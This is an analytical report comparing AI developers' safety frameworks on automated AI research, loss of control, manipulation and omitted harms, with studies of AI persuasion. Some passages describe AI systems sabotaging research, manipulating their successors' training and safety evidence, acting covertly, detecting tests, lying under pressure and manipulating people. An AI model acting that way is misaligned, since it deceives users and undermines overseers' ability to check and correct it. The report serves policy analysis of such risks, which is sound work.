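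The dangers are still connected. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Rodriguez points out that when each generation of models arrives sooner, developers have less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build the next one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.) A model that does AI research also has unusual opportunities for sabotage. Anthropic worries in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that a system used widely inside an AI developer could manipulate its successors' training, and even the evidence about their safety.

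### How developers divide the risks

OpenAI tracks only the speed-up, under the name "AI self-improvement". In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, as shown either by an AI agent that is better than human research scientists or by developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace lasting several months.

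Neither level depends on whether people can still direct the model. OpenAI covers that question mostly under its research categories, which have no thresholds. Its May 2026 compliance framework sets out tiers for loss of control, but OpenAI treats them as exploratory.

Google DeepMind treats automated AI research and loss of control as related risks and covers both in one chapter of its framework. But it sets critical levels for automated research and only a tracked level for loss of control, so its commitment on automated research is firmer.

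xAI took a very different approach in its framework of late 2025. It set a limit on dishonesty, using a benchmark called MASK. The test establishes what a model believes, then puts the model under pressure to say something else, for example by giving it a role in which the truth is inconvenient. xAI's limit is that the model should lie in fewer than 1 in 2 cases.

A model that lied 49% of the time would meet this limit. Even a much stricter limit would only partly address loss of control, because the benchmark measures what a model says in conversation, not what it does with access to computers. Honesty is still relevant because people find it harder to supervise a system that lies to them. But a company could learn more about control by testing whether a model obeys instructions to stop.

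| Company | What its automated research threshold describes | What its loss of control threshold describes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI that could replace all its researchers, or a doubled pace of AI progress | Trusted systems with wide access and some ability to act covertly |
| OpenAI | A skilled assistant for every researcher (High), or fully automated research (Critical) | No threshold in its safety framework, exploratory tiers in its compliance framework |
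| Google DeepMind | AI that greatly speeds up AI development, or fully automates a team's work | A model that might undermine human control by evading basic oversight |
| xAI, late 2025 | None listed | Lying in at least half of the cases on MASK |
| Meta, December 2025 | None listed | None listed |

Anthropic once relied on a single threshold to cover much of this risk. It added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, and in March 2025 split it into two levels, one for automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatically speeding up AI progress. Two months later, it explained that the main danger at the lower level was AI systems independently carrying out sabotage inside the company. The lower level therefore used the ability to do junior research as a proxy for a different danger, that a model might act against its developer.

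Version 3.4 has a separate row for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A system crosses that threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is moderately capable of pursuing goals on its own and hiding what it does. These conditions must together make it plausible that the system could greatly and irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Reliance and access depend on the company as well as the model, so Anthropic could cross this threshold by relying more on an existing model or giving it more access.

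### How Anthropic's research threshold works

Anthropic has two tests for automated AI research, and passing either is enough. Its models pass the first, a substitution test, if they could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. If the researchers cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all of their work for up to $5 billion would pass. Anthropic does not explain the margin, but a model that is too expensive to replace researchers one year may be affordable the next.

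This test is demanding because it requires the models to replace everyone. If AI did 95% of the research but still needed people for the rest, the company would not have reached the threshold this way, however much faster it had become. The alternative, a doubling test, covers that situation. Anthropic considers it met under the following conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest that it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
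2. Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
3. If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

"Twice the rate" means that a company makes as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. In Anthropic's example, developers use 3 times as much computing power each year and also make their algorithms 3 times as efficient. These improvements multiply to give a 9-fold "effective scale-up" in one year and an 81-fold one (9 × 9) in two. Doubling the rate therefore means an 81-fold scale-up in one year, rather than 18-fold.

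The example also shows how much AI might have to contribute. If computing power still grew only 3-fold a year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year to reach 81-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the old rate. If computing power grew faster, AI would have to contribute less, and Anthropic could still count the doubling as long as automation plausibly accounted for a substantial part of it.

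Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff with access to the company's best internal model told METR they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Those figures came from interviews and informal polls, and people are often poor judges of their own speed. Even if the estimates were right, a researcher who writes code much faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish or for a computer to become free.

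### The rewordings of April and July

Anthropic has changed the threshold at least twice since rewriting its policy in February 2026. In April, it revised how it decides whether the threshold has been met. It described that month's update as mostly clarification, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold to match its original intent more closely.

In the July revision, Anthropic decided not to count cases where AI only offsets a slowdown in progress. For example, a shortage of computing power might have halved the rate of AI progress if AI tools had not doubled it again. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, but no faster than before. Anthropic reasoned that there would be a good argument for expecting the trend to continue at a steady pace. It wanted the threshold to mark the beginning of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which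 it said "has proven difficult to operationalize".

That is a reasonable way to define a runaway speed-up. But in the same example, AI would be doing much of the company's research, and it might be just as hard to supervise as if progress had doubled. The row on misaligned systems should cover that danger, so it matters more that Anthropic now separates the two risks.

The revision took effect on July 8, a week before the cutoff date for the model assessments in Anthropic's August Risk Report. The company concluded in the report that its models had not crossed the threshold. Outsiders have reason to ask whether the timing mattered, as they do with Anthropic's rewording of the threshold for novel weapons. However, Anthropic declared four months later that it had met the reworded threshold, which it probably would not have done if it had changed the wording to avoid that outcome.

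Anthropic also suggests in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, but it had not done so by version 3.4. Without them, the company may get little warning before it reaches a threshold meant to mark the start of a runaway process.

### How close Anthropic was

In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant boost from AI but put it at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

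METR, which saw the private report, calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than 2" was therefore accurate, but METR thought "roughly 2" would have been more informative. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate, yet it determines whether the threshold is met. Readers of the public version could easily have thought that Anthropic was further from the threshold than it was.

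The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. Its evidence included scores for three unreleased models better than any the public had seen. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

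METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up. Rodriguez explains that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not account for how long it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI had produced about 80% of the speed-up. Allowing for weaknesses in its evidence, METR estimated the overall speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times, and only for tasks that are easy to measure.

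These ranges include figures well below 2 and well above it, so observed progress alone could not show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The baselines also differ, because METR used the rate before October 2025, while Anthropic's test calls for a rate without significant help from AI. If AI was already speeding up the research before then, METR's multiple understates the full effect.

People who looked at the same evidence disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not been crossed by mid-July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's later assessment that it already had been. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own opinion and had not seen the unredacted report.

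Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a reply published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could also help other companies speed up, which would make the danger worse. This is a serious argument for secrecy, but it also gives a company more reason to withhold the evidence as it gets closer to this threshold.

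### The determination of November 2026

Anthropic's decision became public through its preparations to sell shares. In a filing with the US stock-market regulator on November 2, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version on November 10, it said it had determined that the threshold was met. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relays a report by Gizmodo, describes the same change.

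On November 18, the day before the shares began trading, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a machine-written Swedish summary. The report most likely refers to the determination in the November 10 filing. In the passages Zinner quotes from that filing, Anthropic says only that it is still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold, not that new protections took effect that week, as "activated" may suggest.

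The company based its decision on the doubling test. It relied on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The company also thought the model was not close to replacing its researchers.

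These statements are compatible because the doubling test allows Anthropic to act on what it "expects". This is sensible because benchmark scores measure models that a company has already built, so they show a faster trend only after the research behind it is over. Anthropic admitted in its November 2 filing that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A company that waited for certainty could repeat that mistake when the consequences were much worse.

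But outsiders find a forecast harder to check than a test score. Anthropic did not name the future models, say how much acceleration it expected from them or say when it expected it. Its redactions also prevented METR from discussing forecasts for future models, among other material. The decision was cautious in that Anthropic accepted an unwelcome label before the evidence required it, but the public received very little of the reasoning behind it.

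As of November 12, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors therefore learned of it through a legally required document rather than a voluntary announcement. On November 5, McCandlish had promised that within weeks the company would publish an analysis of where it stood against its policy and what new safety measures it was taking.

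### What the decision changed

Anthropic lists five plans beside this threshold. It will carry out ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-equipped attackers. It will keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It will also assess its models' alignment systematically, improve its own search for jailbreaks until that search outperforms its bounty programmes, and publish Risk Reports on all of this with at least one outside review.

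None of these requires Anthropic to stop training or withhold a model. At least one was largely in place before November. Anthropic said in October that it had met its goal for finding jailbreaks. The comparison behind that claim covered only its classifiers for biological weapons, whereas the plan listed beside the research threshold covers its deployment safeguards in general.

It is also unclear whether the decision triggered every duty that depends on the threshold. Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. In November the company declared that it had met the threshold, but not that any existing model had crossed it. On a narrow reading, no model is yet "highly capable", so the duty does not apply. Anthropic's promise to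 delay development if it is clearly ahead of its rivals uses the same definition, but also covers a model the company is about to build.

Anthropic could remove the doubt by stating which reading it follows. METR's review of the August report suggests that Anthropic is willing to accept outside scrutiny before it has to. But a company can decline a voluntary review, which matters especially when the review could be embarrassing.

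Anthropic did slow down that autumn, though the threshold was apparently not the formal cause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a November 30 essay in which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. He wanted the time to improve the security of the company's weights and the model's alignment. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its first filing, on October 26, two weeks before it declared the threshold met.

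Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for work meant to make future models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. He wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can confirm the new one, and that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety research. The second problem is more serious, because much of the research that makes a model easier to direct also makes it more useful. Still, a six-week delay is more concrete than any of the five plans in the policy. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that Amodei went further on the day the shares began trading, promising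 to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He set no test for when the company would have that confidence.

### Why the promises are softer than those on weapons

Anthropic's promises on three of its risks differ in how easily outsiders could tell whether it had broken them.

| Risk | What Anthropic promises | What would clearly break the promise |
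|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as its current ones | Removing or weakening the classifiers |
| Misaligned AI systems | An account of its models, its monitoring and the level of risk | Leaving these out of its Risk Reports |
| Automated AI research | Security research, records of development work, alignment assessments, its own search for jailbreaks and reviewed reports | Publishing no report, or abandoning a project |

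Anthropic recommends much stricter measures for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them on its own. Anthropic says that, at the threshold for automated research, a developer should argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also show that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. AI systems might by then be producing much of the evidence about their own safety, so Anthropic wants developers to consider whether the systems have manipulated that evidence.

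Other developers have the same weakness. Stelling and colleagues found that safeguards against these risks were underdeveloped in the frameworks they scored. OpenAI's main requirement at its High level for self-improvement is stronger security, which protects against theft but not against a model that misbehaves inside the company.

One reason is technical. A company can protect against weapons by putting a filter between the model and its customers. In automated research, the company itself uses the model, and the dangerous activity is the same work it wants the model to do. Nobody has a filter that would block only the part of AI research that leads to loss of control. Tests are also less reliable, since Anthropic expects models may increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

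Money is another reason, because developers are trying to build models that can do AI research. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. According to Techkoll, Max Tegmark accuses Anthropic of telling potential investors that recursive self-improvement is its competitive advantage. Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against such systems, so this is a hostile account of what the company says in private. But any developer that gave up automated research would fall behind rivals that did not, whereas none falls behind by refusing to help with weapons.

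Anthropic defends its approach by saying it cannot yet tell which tests and safeguards advanced AI will need. It found its earlier practice of listing specific controls for future models "overly rigid", and now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make. It also argues that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would set the pace of AI development.

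These are good reasons not to fix the details in advance, but a company could leave the form of the safety argument open and still promise not to train a more capable model until it had made one. OpenAI comes closer to this by promising to halt at the Critical level, but it sets that level much higher than Anthropic does. OpenAI gives a fivefold speed-up as one sign of a Critical model, far above Anthropic's doubled pace.

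The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called version 3.0 of the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and thought it especially inadequate on automated research. For this risk, the current version is still largely a plan of action, although it promises outside review when a specific condition is met.

A company may prioritise a risk without making firm promises about it. Anthropic lists automated research among its few catastrophic risks and evidently takes it seriously, since it invited METR in and accepted a delay. Yet it promises less about this risk than about known biological weapons, for which it already had working classifiers that cost it relatively little business. A company's priorities may determine which risks it is willing to discuss in a code, but how firmly it commits also depends on whether it has a safeguard that works and that it can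 afford to use.

Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough. It suggests that auditors and standards bodies could do this through voluntary arrangements until governments set up a system. Such arrangements would have no force at this threshold unless companies let the auditors see the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, and accepted a delay if the auditors found the argument inadequate.

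## Manipulation and persuasion

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all build chatbots that can change people's minds, but they disagree about whether a safety framework should cover this ability. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework and removed it in April 2025. Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation in September 2025, while Anthropic's framework has no such threshold.

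### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Harmful manipulation means using a model to change people's beliefs or behaviour, at scale or in high-stakes settings, in ways that harm them or society. Persuasion is a much wider term that covers any attempt to change a belief or behaviour, including a doctor's advice to stop smoking.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion by method. A rational persuader is open about the goal, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves the other person free to judge them. A manipulator bypasses the other person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. On this definition, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails to change their minds.

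The companies' frameworks focus more on results. OpenAI's compliance framework of May 2026 describes the risk as "the strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. Google's threshold requires severe harm, so a chatbot that frightened one customer into buying a useless supplement would fall far below it, even though the chatbot would be manipulative by Akbulut's definition.

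Some cases are hard to classify even by method. Suppose a pension company's chatbot recommends a fund that earns the company higher fees. Everything it tells a customer is true, and she can ask whatever she likes, but it never mentions a cheaper fund or says why it recommends this one. She is reasoning about real evidence, as in rational persuasion, but the company has selected the evidence and hidden its goal. Advertisers and political campaigners routinely select facts, so a rule strict enough to forbid this chatbot might also forbid much ordinary advocacy.

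### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

Under OpenAI's first framework (December 2023), a model was rated Critical for persuasion if it could create content that would persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest, according to the text thezvi quotes. OpenAI at the time ruled out releasing anything rated above "medium", so a High rating for persuasion alone could have blocked a product.

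Version 2 of OpenAI's safety framework did not keep persuasion even as a research category. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that OpenAI would also stop assessing models for persuasion risks before release, and would instead rely on terms of service that restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring how people use its models.

OpenAI argued that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions. It cited its work with C2PA, which sets standards for recording where content comes from, and its support for state laws on the subject. It also said persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm.

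Some critics thought OpenAI had underestimated the harm. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion might be an existential danger to children or to people living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, whose organisation TrueMedia offers tools against AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive. But an AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously found it reasonable to handle the risk through terms of service. He thought persuasion was hard to test for before release and much less clearly defined than a chemical attack or a cyberattack.

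Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" over a different change. The new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. This change also matters for persuasion, because a campaign could fine-tune a model on conversations that had changed people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues withheld most of the transcripts from their study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), partly because of this danger.

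thezvi concentrates on whether people could undo the harm. He accepts that it often makes sense to exclude slow harms that people can remedy, but argues that a sufficiently persuasive AI could talk its victims out of reversing the damage, and could convince its testers that it was not especially persuasive. This is a speculative worry about models far more persuasive than those in the experiments so far. Those are, however, the models that OpenAI's old Critical level described.

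OpenAI now covers manipulation again in its compliance framework, which it wrote partly to meet the EU Code. The company includes a heading for manipulation among the framework's risk tiers, but sets no tiers under it and calls its approach "exploratory". It estimates the severity and probability of harm for the document's other three risks, but not yet for manipulation. Outside rules have therefore led OpenAI to list manipulation as a risk again, but not to commit to a particular response.

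### Google DeepMind's threshold and Anthropic's silence

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its manipulation threshold on September 22, 2025. In the current version of Google's framework, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people, and if this can reasonably be expected to result in additional severe harm. The threshold gives no figure for a "substantial" change.

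Google agrees with OpenAI on some of the facts. It expects manipulation to cause harm more slowly than other misuse and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. But OpenAI cited the need for a societal response to justify removing persuasion from its framework, while Google uses these points only to explain why it does not recommend more expensive security for the model's weights. They disagree mainly about whether a slow harm that society can resist still needs a threshold.

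Google's earlier research probably made the threshold easier to adopt. Its researchers published a classification of the harms from persuasive AI in 2024, and Google DeepMind (2026) describes its manipulation studies as the foundation for how it tests its models. But having tests does not guarantee that a company will keep a threshold. OpenAI also assessed its models for persuasion until it changed its framework.

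Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that the model reached neither the manipulation threshold nor the slightly lower alert threshold that Google uses as an early warning. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective at manipulation than material made without generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models. The comparison with earlier models is only limited reassurance, because it could miss "risk creep", a gradual increase in risk from one model to the next.

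Anthropic has no manipulation threshold, most likely because its policy is narrow in scope. The company has studied the subject elsewhere. Akbulut and colleagues cite its 2024 work on measuring how persuasive language models are.

### Testing before release or monitoring afterwards

OpenAI believes manipulation risks may be "best addressed through system level mitigations", such as monitoring after release, rather than by testing models beforehand. This makes some sense for influence campaigns, because their success depends on much more than the model. Organisers also need accounts, an audience and a way to avoid detection by social media platforms, and their audience hears from their opponents too. Hackenburg and colleagues note that online messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. A mediocre model could therefore do more damage than a highly persuasive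 one if its messages reach many more people.

Tests before release can answer narrower questions, including whether a model will try to persuade people at all. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures this. In August 2025, models including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus almost always attempted persuasion on controversial and conspiratorial topics, but less often on clearly harmful ones. In the later round of tests, GPT and Claude had improved and Gemini had worsened. A model can become more likely to attempt harmful persuasion without getting closer to Google's threshold, which concerns only what a model can do.

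| Question about an influence campaign | Can a test before release answer it? | Can monitoring after release answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Will the model help? | Yes, for the requests in the test | Yes, for the requests customers make |
| Does talking to it change people's minds? | Yes, for volunteers in a study | Rarely, because the company doesn't know what people believe afterwards |
| How many people does the campaign reach? | No | Partly, if it runs on the company's own service |
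| Does it change the result of an election? | No | Not reliably |

Monitoring begins only once a model is in use, and the people running an influence campaign can split their work between several companies' models so that no company sees all of it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot monitor what people do with their copies. Late detection is less serious for a slow influence campaign than for a pathogen, but a campaign aimed at an election may not be detected until after the vote.

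A company also needs to know roughly how persuasive a new model is to decide how closely to monitor its use. If a test showed that a model changed twice as many minds as its predecessor, OpenAI could restrict political uses before release instead of waiting for the first influence campaign. OpenAI's good reasons for relying heavily on monitoring do not justify giving up the tests.

### AI against expert persuaders

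Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position on a 100-point scale. They then chatted by text with either a person or an AI model, without knowing which, and rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group talked to a chatbot about something unrelated to politics.

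The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to world-champion debaters. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. The table shows how many points each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

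| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused | Extra shift caused by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

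The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

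The total number of these claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate ones, and participants were poor at noticing when a persuader made things up. The researchers had told the models to persuade by providing information. People can hardly weigh 37 claims in 14 minutes, so this approach may leave them little room to reason, even though it sounds like rational persuasion.

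In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also found no effect on donations after about four and a half months.

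The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and a £1 donation is a small decision. A million of these 14-minute conversations would take canvassers about 230,000 hours, which is more than 130 people working full time for a year, while an AI company could run them all in a few days. But a campaign would still have to get a million people to take part without being paid.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

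Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. One group read information cards that favoured one side. A second group talked to a model that had a hidden goal of persuading them but was told not to deceive anyone. The third group talked to a model told to use specific manipulative techniques.

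The table, calculated from the study's published counts, shows how many of the participants who started on the other side changed sides.

| Topic | Information cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

For public policy and finance, both versions of the AI changed significantly more minds than the cards, but the difference between the two versions could be due to chance. The instruction to manipulate clearly helped only in health. In the policy conversations, the model told to manipulate used manipulative techniques in 30% of its replies, compared with 9% for the other version. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with fewer changes of mind. A company therefore cannot judge how dangerous a model is just by counting its manipulative replies.

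Manipulative replies are difficult even to count. The researchers used another AI model to identify them. It agreed with expert labels on 95% of clear examples, but with human judgments on only 57% of a harder set.

The researchers compared a conversation with the AI to a set of cards, so part of the AI's advantage may come from people engaging more in a conversation. Results in India often differed from those in the UK and the US, so a test in one country may be a poor guide to another. The study did not examine the use of AI to produce material for influence campaigns.

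### What the results mean for the three companies

Both studies weaken the argument that persuasion is too hard to test before release. Hackenburg's experiments took seven months, which is too long to repeat for every model, but a company could run a smaller version to compare each new model with the last. Google has already tested Gemini 3 Pro with human participants.

The evidence on severity is much weaker. Neither study comes close to showing harm on the scale that OpenAI requires for a tracked category, so OpenAI can reasonably keep persuasion out of its tracked categories under its current definition. But it has less reason to exclude persuasion from its research categories, which carry much lighter duties.

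The results also cast doubt on OpenAI's reliance on society to deal with the problem. Hackenburg and colleagues report that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. If people cannot recognise false claims either, the accuracy of what they hear depends largely on the companies that build and deploy the models.

Anthropic has a similar reason to study the risk formally. Its Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive model in Hackenburg's first three experiments, yet Anthropic is the developer with no manipulation threshold. This does not show that the model is dangerous, but Anthropic could promise to publish an assessment of manipulation risk, as it does for misaligned AI systems, instead of committing to a fixed set of safeguards.

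Google has good reason to keep its manipulation threshold but should make it more precise. Gemini 3 Pro persuaded 46% of its opponents on public policy even without being told to manipulate them, and Google still judged it below the threshold. Outsiders cannot tell what result would have reached it. The threshold also covers only people who interact with the model directly, so it could miss a model that wrote propaganda for human campaigners to post under their own names.

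Neither study tested the effect of talking to the same chatbot repeatedly over several months, as many people now do. If repeated conversations kept the initial 13-point shift from fading, the case for treating manipulation as a severe risk would be much stronger.

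## Harms the frameworks leave to other policies

Companies openly disagree about whether safety frameworks should cover manipulation. With much less debate, most of them leave out discrimination, loss of privacy, harm to children, damage to mental health, job loss, concentration of power, and military and surveillance use.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers catastrophic risks. For "other concerns", the company points to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts, but does not say which harms each one covers. It promises to explain in each Risk Report how it chose the catastrophic risks it assessed, but does not promise to explain why it left other harms out.

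### Where the omitted harms go

The table shows how developers generally handle these harms and where the harms come up in the nine frameworks compared earlier. Details vary between companies.

| Harm | How developers mainly handle it | Closest link to a safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Usage policies and bias tests | Nvidia and Cohere list it |
| Loss of privacy | Usage policies and rules on handling data | Cohere lists privacy violations caused by insecure code |
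| Harm to children | Bans on abusive material and filters on training data | Cohere lists sexual exploitation |
| Damage to mental health | Model training and product design | None lists it as a separate risk |
| Job loss | Research | None lists it as a separate risk |
| Concentration of power | Research and company governance | Part of Anthropic's reasoning on automated research |
| Military and surveillance use | Usage policies and contracts | Nvidia gives both a high risk rating |

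A usage policy tells customers what they may not do with a model but, unlike a capability threshold, does not bind the developer. If 10,000 customers break a rule against spying on people, the developer can close their accounts, but the rule does not require it to withdraw the model or delay the next one.

Developers address mental health harms mostly through product design. A company can train its chatbot to respond carefully to a distressed user, or give parents more control, but it decides for itself when these measures are good enough. Usage policies are unsuited to preventing job loss, because replacing paid work with software is usually legal and is what many customers want. Developers can study the effects, but doing so does not commit them to act on what they find.

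Anthropic partly covers concentration of power. Its threshold for automated research includes progress fast enough to cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Anthropic also recommends safeguards against misuse by a developer's own chief executive. But the research threshold concerns the speed of research, so a company could sell a less capable model to most of the world and gain enormous influence without crossing it.

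Anthropic also expects that its threshold for misaligned systems may one day apply to AI used inside governments. The danger there is sabotage by the AI system, so the threshold would not cover a government that used an obedient system to watch its citizens.

### Biased hiring under two kinds of rule

Discrimination in hiring shows how much the choice of rule matters. Cohere (2025), which sells AI models to businesses, gives the example of a model that summarises CVs for hiring managers. It rates both the likelihood and the severity of a discriminatory outcome as high.

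Suppose a model's summaries of job applications are slightly less flattering when an applicant's name suggests a particular ethnic group, and this lowers the group's chance of an interview by two percentage points. If employers use the model on 10 million applications and half come from that group, the group loses 100,000 interviews.

A usage policy that forbids unlawful discrimination commits each employer not to discriminate, but these employers discriminate unintentionally and probably without knowing it. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, which looks like any other. Cohere monitors for deliberate abuse where it can see how customers use its models, and it can revoke their access. In its own example, however, the CVs are in the employer's private cloud, where Cohere has no access to customers' data. Even if one employer discovered the problem and stopped using the model,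 the others would keep using it.

If the developer instead had a release threshold, it would test the model before launch on 20,000 pairs of CVs that differed only in the applicant's name. It would hold the model back if the gap between the groups exceeded one percentage point. A test of that size could reliably detect a two-point gap, and the developer would then have to fix the model before any employer used it.

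A threshold for hiring discrimination would have to measure how a model behaves, whereas one for biological weapons measures what a model is able to do. This is because any model that can summarise CVs can do so unfairly. Its behaviour might change with the language of the CV or the employer's instructions, and a model that ignored names might still penalise certain postcodes. A model that crossed the threshold would also be withheld from customers who never use it for hiring. A release test can catch a bias that the model shows almost everywhere, but the developer would still need a usage policy for discrimination that an employer introduces.

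Cohere already has something close to such a test. It considers a model ready to launch when evaluations show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions, and these evaluations include BOLD, a public benchmark for bias in generated text. A worse result on bias could therefore delay a release. But the standard is relative, so a new model may be just as biased as the last one. Small declines could also add up without blocking a launch. If each of five new versions widened a two-point gap by 0.3 points, and Cohere judged each change insignificant, the gap would grow to 3.5 points.

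### How Nvidia and Cohere rate risks by use

Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes models, starts its risk assessment from how a product will be used. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company rates each product from 1 to 5 on what it can do, where customers will use it and how independently it acts, then uses the highest of the three ratings. Retail use gets a 1 and healthcare a 3. Defence and biometric identification (which includes facial recognition) both get a 4.

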